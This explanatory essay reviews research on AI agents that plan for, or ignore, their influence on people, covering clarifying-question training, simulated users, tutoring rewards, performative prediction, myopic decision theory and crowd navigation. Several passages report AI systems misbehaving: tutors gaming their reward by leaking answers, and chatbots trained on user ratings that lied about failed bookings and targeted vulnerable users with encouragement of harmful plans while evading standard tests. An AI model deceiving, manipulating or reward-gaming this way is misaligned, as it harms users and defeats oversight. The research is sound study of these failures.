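Language models often answer an ambiguous request by guessing what the user meant. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that the usual ratings encourage this. Someone who rates a single reply may prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question, even if the answer rests on a guess. So they trained models to ask such questions and compared ways of scoring them.

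For each query, a model wrote six candidate questions. In the single-reply condition, an off-the-shelf reward model, trained on 3.8 million comparisons between single replies, ranked them. In the look-ahead condition, several simulated users, each wanting a different answer, responded to each question. A second model then answered each user, and the question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. Both conditions used the same candidate questions, training method and answering model.

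The test set had 1,960 factual questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. The measure is F1, which combines the share of the system's answers that are right with the share of the expected answers that it finds. Each cell gives the result for single-reply scoring first, then for looking ahead.

| Base model | All questions | Ambiguous | Unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 28.3 → 32.8 | 25.7 → 28.2 | 31.0 → 38.3 |
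| Llama 3 (8B) | 30.9 → 36.5 | 26.7 → 31.7 | 36.2 → 42.9 |
| Gemma (7B) | 29.5 → 33.9 | 25.7 → 28.6 | 33.9 → 40.7 |

Looking one exchange ahead added 4.4 to 5.6 points, or about 15% to 18%, while single-reply scoring barely improved two of the three models. Before this stage of training, Llama 3 had scored 31.5 and Gemma had scored 28.8.

The last column is odd because clarifying questions should matter most when a query is ambiguous, yet all three models gained more on the unambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. A less favorable explanation is that the simulated users know the answer they want, so their responses can contain clues. The researchers discarded responses that contained the answer itself, but hints could remain. A real person who asks who won a match usually doesn't know the answer and so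 can't hint at it. The gain of 2.5 to 5.0 points on ambiguous questions is therefore a better guide, although hints may have contributed to it too.

These systems also question the user every time, which would be tiresome in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained another version that could choose whether to ask or answer. It scored 0.9 to 4.3 points higher with look-ahead preferences than without them.

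### Looking further ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to writing, coding and mathematics. They score a reply by how well the whole conversation is likely to turn out:

$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid h,\, m)}\,[\,R^*(h, m, f)\,]$$

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *m* is the reply, *f* is the rest of the conversation and R\* is the reward for the whole conversation. To estimate this, they drew three continuations for each reply, in which the model talked for up to two more turns with a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person with a goal. The reward combines task success with a judge's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for length. A path-cut version would draw the user's future messages from a distribution that does not depend on *m*.

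In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A provides code immediately, with extra steps that the user didn't ask for. Reply B asks what the user needs. A judge of helpfulness prefers A because it looks more complete. Both replies score zero on a test of the code, since A's code is wrong and B contains none. When the score also counts the next two or three turns, B does far better, because the user's answer leads to code that passes every test. Nearly all of B's value is the mediated part described in the previous section.

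The average relative gain was 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity, compared with a model that was instructed to be proactive but received no extra training. The absolute gains in task performance were modest. Accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, the pass rate for code from 11% to 13%, and the similarity of a finished document to its target from 35.0 to 36.8 on a 100-point scale. The interactivity figure is less informative because interactivity was part of the training reward.

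The baseline was untrained, so these gains combine the effect of looking ahead with the effect of training itself. Wu and colleagues separated the two on the document task by also training models on three kinds of immediate reward, one of which had the same components as the full reward but no look-ahead. The models that looked ahead produced documents closer to the target, in shorter and more interactive conversations, than the models trained on immediate rewards.

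In a user study of CollabLLM, 201 people wrote documents with an anonymous assistant. Users of CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the untrained model and took 10.4% less time, though some complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. In a separate test, training raised the share of ambiguous questions on which the model asked for clarification from 16% to 53%, but also lowered the share of clear questions that it answered directly from 90% to 72%.

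Much of the benefit may come early in a conversation. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a method that divides the credit for a conversation among its turns. In one mathematics tutoring session, the method consistently gave the most credit to the first reply, which cleared up an ambiguity.

### What the simulated user is like

An assistant that plans for its effect on people needs a model of them, but language models playing users tend to be more cooperative and better organised than real users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much this difference matters. They trained copies of the same small assistant against different simulated users. One was a language model instructed to play a person, as in CollabLLM. Another was the same language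 model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

In a study modelled on Wu and colleagues', 283 people wrote documents with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained against the role-playing user did no better than the untrained assistant, with a win rate of 50.6%. The one trained against the more realistic user had a win rate of 58.1%. The first result casts some doubt on the reliability of CollabLLM's gains, although the two projects used different assistants and rewards.

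Suh and colleagues also ran the comparison that matters most here. They trained an assistant to write one good reply at a time, using real conversations as the context and the same judges, scoring rules and learning method. In simulated conversations, the judges scored the assistants out of 100. With a simulated user that no assistant had met in training, the results were:

| Assistant | Score |
|---|---|
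| Untrained | 61.1 |
| Trained on single replies | 80.9 |
| Trained to look ahead, role-playing user (best version) | 76.8 |
| Trained to look ahead, realistic user | 82.8 |

Single-reply training gained 19.8 points, about nine-tenths of the best assistant's 21.7-point gain. Looking ahead with the realistic user added between 0.9 and 2.2 points across all five simulated users. The third row suggests that planning around an unrealistic picture of people can be worse than not planning, though the single-reply assistant also had the advantage of learning from real conversations.

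On a benchmark of real conversations, the two best assistants scored almost the same, meeting 61.0% and 61.5% of the judges' criteria. But each assistant writes only the last reply in a conversation, so the benchmark can't measure the benefit of a question that would have helped later. The 283 participants did not try the single-reply assistant, so this whole comparison depends on AI judges and mostly on simulated users.

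The gain is much smaller here than in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, probably mostly because the tasks differ. Zhang and colleagues studied clarifying questions, which are useful only if someone answers them. In ordinary conversation, many replies are useful without a response, and a judge can recognise a good one without seeing how the user reacts. All of these models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model might gain more or less from looking ahead.

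### Inside a tutor's training loop

Teaching depends much more on the other person than answering questions does. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to tutor mathematics by testing what a simulated student could do after being tutored.

1. **State.** The tutor has a problem and the conversation so far, which may begin with the student's own attempt.
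2. **Reply.** The tutor writes a message, such as a hint or a question.
3. **Simulated student.** A second language model responds as the student. Steps 1 to 3 repeat until the tutor ends the conversation or it reaches 16 turns.
4. **Later test.** With the conversation in view, the student model attempts the problem several times. The share of correct answers is the test score, $r_{\text{sol}}$.
5. **Judges.** Another language model reads the whole conversation and checks whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether it was helpful. The verdict $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise.
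6. **Reward.** The conversation earns $r = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda(1 - r_{\text{ped}})$, where λ sets the penalty for bad teaching. The training method compares eight conversations about the same problem and makes the tutor's messages in the better ones more likely.

As a causal diagram, with an X on the arrow that a path-cut objective would delete:

```
conversation so far  -->   tutor's reply
tutor's reply        -X->  student's state
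student's state      -->   student's next message  -->  conversation so far
student's state      -->   later test              -->  reward
whole conversation   -->   judges' verdict         -->  reward
```

If the student's state were held fixed, all eight conversations would get the same test score. Since the method learns only from differences between them, the tutor would learn nothing from the test. It could still learn from the judges' opinion of its words.

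Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained one tutor without the test score, then tested the tutors on 500 new problems. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to measuring what is lost when a tutor isn't trained on its effect on the student. The middle column shows the rise in the student's success rate, in percentage points.

| Tutor | Rise in success rate | Conversations that gave away the answer |
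|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Test score only (λ = 0) | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Test score, with a strict penalty from the judges | 12.6 | 5.3% |
| The same, with private planning before each reply | 20.5 | 6.9% |
| Judges only | 7.6 | 3.4% |

The judges-only tutor lost 5.0 points compared with one of the two strict versions that kept the test score and 12.9 compared with the other, or 40% and 63% of the benefit to the student. Those two versions leaked slightly more often, but this explains little of the difference. Even if every extra leak had turned a certain failure into a certain success, leaks would account for only 1.9 and 3.5 of those points.

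A tutor that completely ignored its influence on the student might do worse than the judges-only tutor. The judges read the student's messages as well as the tutor's, so the judges-only tutor could still earn approval by getting the student to respond well. Whoever wrote the judges' instructions also already knew something about what helps students learn.

The tutor in the second row of the table was rewarded only for the test score. It achieved by far the largest rise in success, but did so by giving away the answer in nine conversations out of ten. This influenced the student exactly as the reward required while teaching very little. Tutors with low penalties sometimes evaded their instructions by asking for trivial fragments of the solution, such as "2+3=?". The strict judges nearly stopped this, but success then rose much less.

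A tutor can also find easy ways to score well when it looks only one step ahead. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, scored each tutor message by a weighted sum:

$$s = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\,r$$

Here *y* is the predicted probability that the student's next answer will be correct, and *r* is a mark for teaching quality. Setting λ to 0 removes *y* from the score. With equal weights, the average predicted probability rose from 0.47 to 0.65. GPT-4o, a much larger model, averaged 0.49 and had almost the same mark for teaching quality.

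The tutor raised the predicted chance of a correct answer mainly by setting easier tasks. When a student was struggling with a profit calculation, it asked the student to divide $50 by 2. That may be good teaching, since many tutors break problems into steps, but it would make a correct answer more likely whether or not the student learned anything. The same model supplied the training scores and predicted the students' answers for the final evaluation. Two human raters ranked the trained tutor's messages as the most likely to get a correct answer, but their rankings hardly agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement).

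A tutor with no weight on the student's answer scored lower for teaching quality than one with a weight of a quarter. This is slightly surprising, because the teaching-quality score doesn't take the student's response into account, yet giving that response some weight seems to have improved the score.

More realistic simulations may help tutors, as they helped assistants. *StudentSim* (2026) fits its simulated student to data from real learners and rewards the tutor for how much the student's answers improve after guidance. Expert raters judged this tutor more accurate and more personal than one trained with a model that only role-played a student.

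### A trial with real students

None of those tutoring results measures what a person learned, a gap that is common in the field. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found many evaluations of teaching style, but much less evidence of learning gains in people, and even less of learning that lasts or carries over to new problems. The existing human studies suggest that these tutors can work, depending on how they structure the teaching and how engaged the students are.

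Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, provide some of the best evidence on planning. They ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools and analysed results for 770 students. Everyone had the same lessons and chatbot. Half the students, chosen at random, worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while a planning algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

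The algorithm uses a student's attempts and chats to estimate their starting level, their learning speed and the highest level they can reach. It then simulates many possible sequences of problems, finds the one that leads to the best performance, assigns the first problem in that sequence, and plans again using the student's result. A path-cut version couldn't choose problems this way, because it would score every sequence the same.

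Students given the planned sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without devices, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The uncertainty is considerable, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.28. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

This probably overestimates what planning contributes, because the fixed sequence did not adapt to students at all. The trial did not include a simple rule, such as setting a harder problem after two quick successes, which would adapt to students without predicting its effect on them. It also tested only the choice of problems, and a tutor might gain more or less from planning how to word an explanation.

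The two groups completed almost the same number of problems, but students with the planned sequence spent more time and made more attempts. This extra engagement statistically accounts for nearly the whole gain. Chung and colleagues caution that they did not assign engagement at random, so it may not be the cause. If it is, the tutor helped students by getting them to keep working, much as a social media feed gets people to keep scrolling.

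### When the reward is the user's rating

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. They started with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their settings, but within a few rounds it had learned to manipulate and deceive.

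In one setting, the user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. Users tend to give a bad rating when they hear about an error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users describe a temptation such as drug use and reward encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them.

Williams and colleagues varied the share of users who rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful plans. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from how they described themselves and encouraged their plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

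Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up three-quarters of the training set. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model switched from falsely claiming success to steering users away from booking, which was subtler.

The experiment used simulated users, so it can't measure how common susceptible people are. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough to produce the behaviour, and the 2% result supports this. The behaviour also appeared in models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters.

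These conversations were only one or two turns long, and the model encouraged harmful plans in a single reply. Limiting training to single replies therefore does not protect against this behaviour when the score is the user's own reaction, because the model can still raise its score by influencing the user. The single-reply training that Suh and colleagues used comes closer to removing that incentive because outside judges gave the scores. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. They expect better training methods to change that.

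The chatbot that lied about bookings and the assistant that asked what the user needed before writing any code both planned for how their replies would affect the user. If the booking chatbot ignored that effect, it would have no reason to lie about the failed booking, but it would also have no reason to ask which day the user wants to travel.

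## Why does ignoring its influence make an agent mispredict people?

A path-cut agent works out what each of its actions would achieve if people behaved as they do under the default action. If people would respond differently to some other action, the agent's forecast for that action is wrong. The size of the mistake is the mediated part, M, from the split given earlier:

$$\underbrace{U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}}_{\text{what the agent calculates}} - \underbrace{U_a}_{\text{what it should expect}} = -M(a)$$

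The mistake can go in either direction. In the flood example, the agent was too pessimistic about warning the person when silence was the default, and too optimistic about silence when warning was the default. The error is zero for the default action, so an agent that mostly takes it will look well calibrated, and its mistakes about people will show up only when it does something else.

Whether the agent falsely believes that people will not react to it depends on its design. With a path-specific objective, the agent could forecast a person's reaction correctly and then leave that forecast out when it scores its actions. An LCDT agent's only prediction when it chooses is that people will not react. Either way, the agent ranks its actions as if people would not react. A driverless car makes the same mistake when it expects nobody to make room for it.

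### The burnt kite

In the discussion of *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Joe Collman describes an LCDT agent that can either remark on the weather or burn somebody's kite. The owner can steer the kite left, steer it right or gesticulate angrily, and the agent starts by giving each of these a probability of one third. LCDT makes the agent assume that its action can't affect the owner's decision, so when it considers burning the kite, it must still assign a probability of two thirds to the owner continuing to fly it.

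Collman thinks this is worse than an ordinary bad forecast. A model can consistently describe a person who ignores what the agent did, with only an odd assumption about how the person thinks, but it can't consistently describe a person who still has an option that the agent has destroyed. Suppose the agent's prior over its own actions gives a 10% chance of burning the owner's kite. The agent then has to assume a 90% chance that the owner will have a kite to fly, even while it considers burning the kite. This is consistent only if the agent believes that burning the kite does nothing.

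His stronger claim is that nearly every real action has this problem, because almost anything an agent does changes, at least slightly, what somebody can do later. Parking a van, for instance, leaves one less space for everyone else. So if the agent's model is realistic except that its actions can't change anybody's options, then in that model its actions can't change anything. A coherent agent of this kind would believe that it has no effect on the world and would have no reason to prefer one action to another. Otherwise, the agent's model is incoherent, and it is 99% sure that the kite has gone and 80% sure that its owner is flying it.

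Shimi agrees that an LCDT agent can't believe it influences other agents, but he doesn't accept that its model is incoherent, because by the time the agent decides, the model no longer contains the knowledge that would contradict the deletion of the link. Hubinger is willing to accept the incoherence because it arises only when the agent decides and doesn't interfere with learning, so the agent can still learn that people stop flying kites that have burned.

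Holtman says the altered model would predict that the owner mimes flying a kite, perhaps holding a rope with nothing on the end. He finds this weird but not contradictory, because a causal model always computes a score for any action, however strange the scene. But the score may be garbage, because strange scenes can push parts of the model far outside the situations they were trained on. The agent could then do something ineffective or even dangerous. Holtman also thinks that deliberately making a model inaccurate in the right way may suppress a dangerous incentive while leaving the agent fairly good at its job.

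Holtman's reply settles whether the agent can compute an answer, and Collman accepts that the altered models are coherent in their own terms, but he still worries that the answers will be bad. Accurate learning doesn't remove this worry. It helps the agent predict what people do for reasons unconnected with its present action, such as flying kites on windy days. But the cut discards whatever the agent has learned about how people react to its actions before it chooses one.

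### Deleting itself to free disk space

When Hubinger asked what bad things an agent with such a model would do, Collman suggested that it might delete itself to free up disk space. An LCDT agent assumes that its present action doesn't affect its later decisions, so it expects its future self to produce the same output even after the deletion. The extra disk space then looks like a gain with no downside.

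Collman later noticed that this depends on how somebody draws the causal diagram. Here are two ways to draw it:

```
delete itself  -->  free disk space
delete itself  -->  future self's use of memory  -->  free disk space
```

With the first diagram, the agent sees the gain and deletes itself. With the second, the gain runs through the agent's future self, so LCDT cuts it off and deletion looks useless. An ordinary planner would make the same decision with either diagram, because both describe the same facts. This seems a more serious problem than the miming kite owner, because designers could draw an accurate diagram and still get either behaviour, depending on a detail they may not have thought about.

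Hubinger considers the self-deletion "totally fine", again because developers would see it during training. He adds that an agent whose only objective is to imitate some sensible decision process wouldn't delete itself if that process wouldn't. Relying on developers to notice works well for a mistake as conspicuous as self-deletion, but less well when the agent misjudges something that unfolds slowly, such as whether people will still trust it in a year, because training may end before anyone sees the damage.

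Collman also sketches a fix. Designers could add a node immediately after the agent's decision to represent the predicted change in everyone's options, and have LCDT treat that node as part of an agent. The cut would then block every effect on what people can do, and the model would no longer contradict itself. But the agent would believe that most of its actions achieve almost nothing. For example, it would predict that its attempt to burn the kite will fail.

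Designers can avoid most of these errors by marking only the owner's preferences as delicate. An agent with a path-specific objective can then work out that the kite is gone and that nobody can fly it. It will be wrong only about how the loss changes what the owner wants.

### Two roads and an app

So far the agent has made one decision. An agent that acts every day can update its assumptions based on what people actually did, but this may not solve the problem, as an invented example shows.

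Every morning the same drivers follow an app's advice about which of two roads to take. Road A takes 10 + 20*x* minutes, where *x* is the share of drivers who use it, and road B always takes 25. The app sends everyone to whichever road was faster yesterday. In effect, it holds people's behaviour fixed, as a path-cut agent does, but updates the assumed behaviour every night to match that day's traffic. Suppose that everyone used road B the day before the app started.

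| Day | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Advice | Actual journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25 | everyone takes A | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 25 | everyone takes B | 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 25 | everyone takes A | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 25 | everyone takes B | 25 |

The pattern repeats forever, and the average journey takes 27.5 minutes. On day 2 the forecast for the recommended road is exactly right, but the advice is still poor, because road A is empty and the first few drivers to use it would have needed only about 10 minutes. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the app's records are already accurate. The error comes from treating the time on road A as independent of the app's advice.

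A more cautious app could move drivers gradually. Suppose it starts with everyone on B and each day moves 2% of drivers to the faster road for each minute of difference in travel time. The share on A goes from 0 to 30%, then to 48%, then to about 59%, and settles at 75%. Both roads then take 25 minutes, the forecasts come true every day, and the app has no reason to change its advice.

An app that plans for its effect on traffic would instead minimise the average journey time,

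$$x(10 + 20x) + 25(1 - x) = 20x^2 - 15x + 25,$$

which is lowest when *x* is 0.375. With 37.5% of drivers on A, that road takes 17.5 minutes and the average is about 22.2. The cautious app nearly found this by accident, because the average was 22.3 minutes when it had 30% of drivers on A. But it kept moving people across, since A still looked faster than B. Having settled at 75%, it calculates that halving the traffic on A would leave the average at 25 minutes, because it assumes that both roads will go on taking 25.

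The better plan has a drawback. Five in eight drivers are on road B, and any one of them could save 7.5 minutes by ignoring the advice and taking road A. If the app publishes the true times, drivers have a reason to switch to A until the advantage disappears, and the average goes back to 25 minutes. So the app that plans for its influence, unlike the other two, has a reason to hide the times from its users.

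Real navigation apps face a similar problem. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) give the example of drivers leaving a concert who all take the road an app predicts will be fastest, which makes it slow. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) adds that drivers who notice this may learn to ignore the app. In *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions* (2026), Google Research coordinated trips in ten large US cities to spread out traffic, and found that coordinating even a small fraction of them measurably raised driving speeds across a city. This is good evidence that planning for the combined effect of advice can help real drivers, although the trial didn't compare the two invented apps described here.

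### Stable and optimal forecasts

Forecasts that change what they forecast are called *performative* in machine learning. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues set out the theory of *performative prediction* in 2020. Let θ stand for a predictive model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce once somebody puts that model to use. The expected loss of a model θ on the data produced under another model θ′ is

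$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta')) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta')}[\,\ell(z;\theta)\,]$$

where *z* is a piece of data and ℓ is the loss. There are two things a designer might look for:

$$\text{stable:}\;\; \theta_S \in \arg\min_\theta \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_S)) \qquad \text{optimal:}\;\; \theta_O \in \arg\min_\theta \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta))$$

A model is stable if it has the lowest loss on the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data it would produce. In the traffic example, where the loss is journey time, sending 75% of drivers to A is stable and sending 37.5% is optimal. A path-cut agent makes the comparison that defines stability, because it compares actions while holding people's behaviour fixed.

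In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) use game theory to compare optimal and stable models. An optimal model is like the move of a leader who commits first and anticipates how others will respond. A stable model is like a Nash equilibrium, in which each side does its best given what the other is doing.

Stability has the advantage that a designer can check for it by looking only at the data the model produces, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain. To find the optimal model, the designer also has to know how people would respond to every other model, including models nobody has used. When forecasts affect people only weakly and smoothly, a stable model can approximate the optimal one well, and a designer who knows little about people's responses may reasonably settle for it.

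Sometimes no single model is stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats an example from the 2020 work in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most ½ and 0 if it is higher. We can read this as a school that helps only students whose predicted chance of graduating is ½ or less, where students graduate only if they get help. After a forecast of 0, a student gets help and graduates. The model retrains on that result and forecasts 1 for the next such student, who gets no help and drops out. The forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever and are always completely wrong.

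The optimal forecast is ½, which has a squared error of ¼ instead of 1. But the student needs only a forecast low enough to bring help, and a forecast of 0 does that just as well despite being wrong. Real schools have similar cut-offs. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from Wisconsin that a student's chance of graduating jumps when the prediction falls below the threshold for extra help.

### Finding a stable forecast, and whether to want one

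Early theory showed that repeated retraining converges to a stable model when feedback is weak, meaning that a number ρ is below 1. This number grows with how strongly the data respond to the model and falls with how sharply the loss penalises departures from the best model. Anagnostides and colleagues recently proved that when ρ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which computer scientists don't expect to find an efficient method. This remains true when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly.

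Designers can get round this by switching between models at random. In the paper on online algorithms, Farina and Perdomo prove that *no-regret* methods, a large class of ordinary learning methods, produce a stable *mixture* of models however people respond. A no-regret method's average loss is, in the long run, no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. If the designer picks at random from all the models such a method has produced, no single model would have done noticeably better on the resulting data. In the school example, the designer could choose at random between a forecast of ½ and one very slightly higher.

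This method may require the designer to deploy many models, and a company that collects data every minute might release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number needed for an error of at most ε to roughly *d* log(1/ε), where *d* is the number of parameters in the model. They also prove that no method can do much better when ε is small. The result should suit models with few parameters, but it offers little help for a language model with billions of them.

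A designer who achieves stability may still end up with poor forecasts. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that it is always possible to find well-calibrated forecasts, even when publishing them changes what happens. For yes-or-no outcomes, these forecasts are also stable. Yet they can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest loss of any available forecast, because calibration doesn't measure what the forecaster could achieve by steering events.

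Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability that a bank will fail, and depositors react in a way that always makes that probability correct. A forecast of 50% is then perfectly calibrated, but its expected squared error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast in this example. If the forecaster publishes 0%, nobody withdraws money, the bank survives and the error is zero. A forecast of 100% also has zero error, because everyone withdraws and the bank fails. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy therefore gains by steering people, and has no reason to prefer saving the bank to ruining it. Here, the argument for planning one's influence depends entirely on having a better objective than accuracy.

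Changing people also limits how much an agent can learn about them. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) studies models that learn from some people, such as an app's existing users, and make predictions about a wider population. In the worst case, the existing users act as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on the data it has and fails elsewhere. The paper finds a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning about it, though retraining on the distorted data can sometimes improve the guarantees. This matters for Hubinger's reply about the kite, because separating learning from deciding keeps the cut out of the agent's model but doesn't ensure that the agent's data show how people in general would respond.

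### Clickbait and lost trust

An agent that ignores how people react to it misses both the harm and the good that result from those reactions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of a recommender that can show a user clickbait. The clickbait gets a higher reward at first, but the user becomes disillusioned with the recommendations, and later rewards are lower. A system that plans one step ahead always chooses clickbait, whereas one that plans further ahead does not.

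Their example concerns a short planning horizon, which is related to a path cut but not the same. The one-step system ignores everything that happens later, while a path-cut agent may plan years ahead and ignore only effects that run through people. Both can make the same mistake, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a trusting reader clicks 6 times a day on ordinary headlines and 10 times on clickbait. After one day of clickbait, the reader loses trust for good and clicks 2 times a day on ordinary headlines or 3 times on clickbait. For simplicity, the agents that plan ten days ahead compare only ten days of clickbait with ten days of ordinary headlines.

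| Agent | Expected clicks from clickbait | Expected clicks from ordinary headlines | Actual clicks over ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one day ahead | 10 | 6 | 37 |
| Plans ten days ahead, assumes trust stays as it is | 100 | 60 | 37 |
| Plans ten days ahead, foresees the loss of trust | 37 | 60 | 60 |

Planning further ahead doesn't correct the path-cut agent's choice, and it makes the forecast worse, because the agent counts on ten days of trust that disappears after one. The agent keeps showing clickbait even after it sees that the reader has lost trust, because it takes the disillusioned reader as given and compares 3 clicks for clickbait with 2 for the alternative.

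Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But they also show why a long horizon can be dangerous when an agent accounts for its influence. In one example, a recommender can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Under his original preferences, Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but under his new preferences he rates each later one at +100. If the recommender maximises the ratings Bob gives at the time, changing him increases the total once it plans more than two steps ahead. An agent that holds Bob's original preferences fixed would leave him alone, because it would expect −100 from every exposure.

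So the assumption that protects Bob also leads the agent to lose the other reader's trust. Designers can try to separate the two cases by marking political beliefs as delicate and leaving trust out, much as Farquhar and colleagues left out users' loyalty to a service. The agent would then foresee that clickbait drives readers away. But it would also have a reason to win their trust by any means that works, including pretending to be more reliable than it is.

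## What happens to robots and cars that treat people as unaffected by them?

A robot crossing a crowded room has to predict where people will walk, and people walk differently when a robot is coming towards them. Many robots instead forecast everyone else's path as if the room contained no robot, and then look for a way through. These forecasts contain the same error as a path-cut agent's, although the robots' engineers weren't trying to prevent manipulation, so the robots offer a physical test of the harm the error does.

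### The freezing robot

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described what they called the *freezing robot problem*. In a complex enough crowd, the robot's planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes a pointless detour. Usually a safe path exists, and a person would walk through.

The robot gets stuck like this:

1. It forecasts each pedestrian's path separately, from how that person has moved so far.
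2. The forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it goes, so the area each person might occupy grows.
3. In a dense crowd these areas join up and cover the floor between the robot and its goal.
4. Every path now seems likely to end in a collision, so the robot stays where it is.

Uncertainty looks like the culprit, and many engineers responded by trying to predict individual pedestrians more precisely. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, a doctoral thesis, explains why this can't be enough. Suppose the robot knows every person's future path exactly. The cost of a robot path $f_R$ is then

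$$c(f_R,\, \bar z_1, \dots, \bar z_n)$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the known path of person *i*. The floor stays the same size, so each extra person leaves less of it free, and the cheapest remaining path gets worse. Three friends walking abreast can block a corridor completely, even if they would gladly let the robot pass. The forecast is perfect only for a corridor with no robot in it.

### Letting people make room

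People get through crowds because everyone adjusts a little. Trautman's solution is to forecast the robot and the people together:

$$p(f_R, f_1,\dots,f_n \mid z)\;\propto\;\psi(f_R, f_1,\dots,f_n)\;p(f_R\mid z)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(f_i\mid z)$$

Here each *f* is a whole path and *z* is what the robot has observed so far. The new part is ψ, the product of the factors $1-\alpha e^{-d^2/2h^2}$ for every pair of travellers at every moment, where *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the safety margin, and α is just below 1. Each factor is close to 1 when the pair are far apart and close to 0 when they nearly touch.

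In practice, the robot does the following:

1. It forecasts each person's path separately, as before, and forecasts its own path in the same way from its goal.
2. It samples combinations of paths, one for each traveller, and gives little weight to any combination in which two of them come too close.
3. It picks the most probable combination. In the corridor, this could be one where the robot keeps going and the friends move apart.
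4. It takes the first step of its own path, observes what people do, and starts again.

If somebody refuses to move, the new observations soon outweigh the assumption that they will, and the robot goes round them.

### Lunchtime in a cafeteria

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. The robot had to travel 6 metres through a lunchtime crowd of five to thirty people. People hardly noticed the first version of the robot, which matters if its plan relies on them making room, so the researchers gave it a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

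Over about three months they completed 488 runs. An operator stayed nearby and stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was giving way. The table shows the share of unsafe runs for three of the planners. The joint planners happened to face thinner crowds, so the last column uses the published counts to estimate how often they would have failed in the mix of crowd densities that the separate planner faced.

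| Planner | Unsafe runs | Share | Share at matched densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts, with a model of people's destinations | 80 of 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint forecast, simple version | 25 of 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Joint forecast, with a model of people's destinations | 21 of 108 | 19% | 32% |

Trautman and colleagues conclude that modelling cooperation made the robot more than three times as safe. After the correction, it is about twice as safe, but this estimate depends on a small number of runs in the densest crowds. The simple joint planner still did better than the separate planner, even though it had less information about where people were going. This supports the argument that predicting individuals more accurately doesn't make up for leaving out their reactions to the robot.

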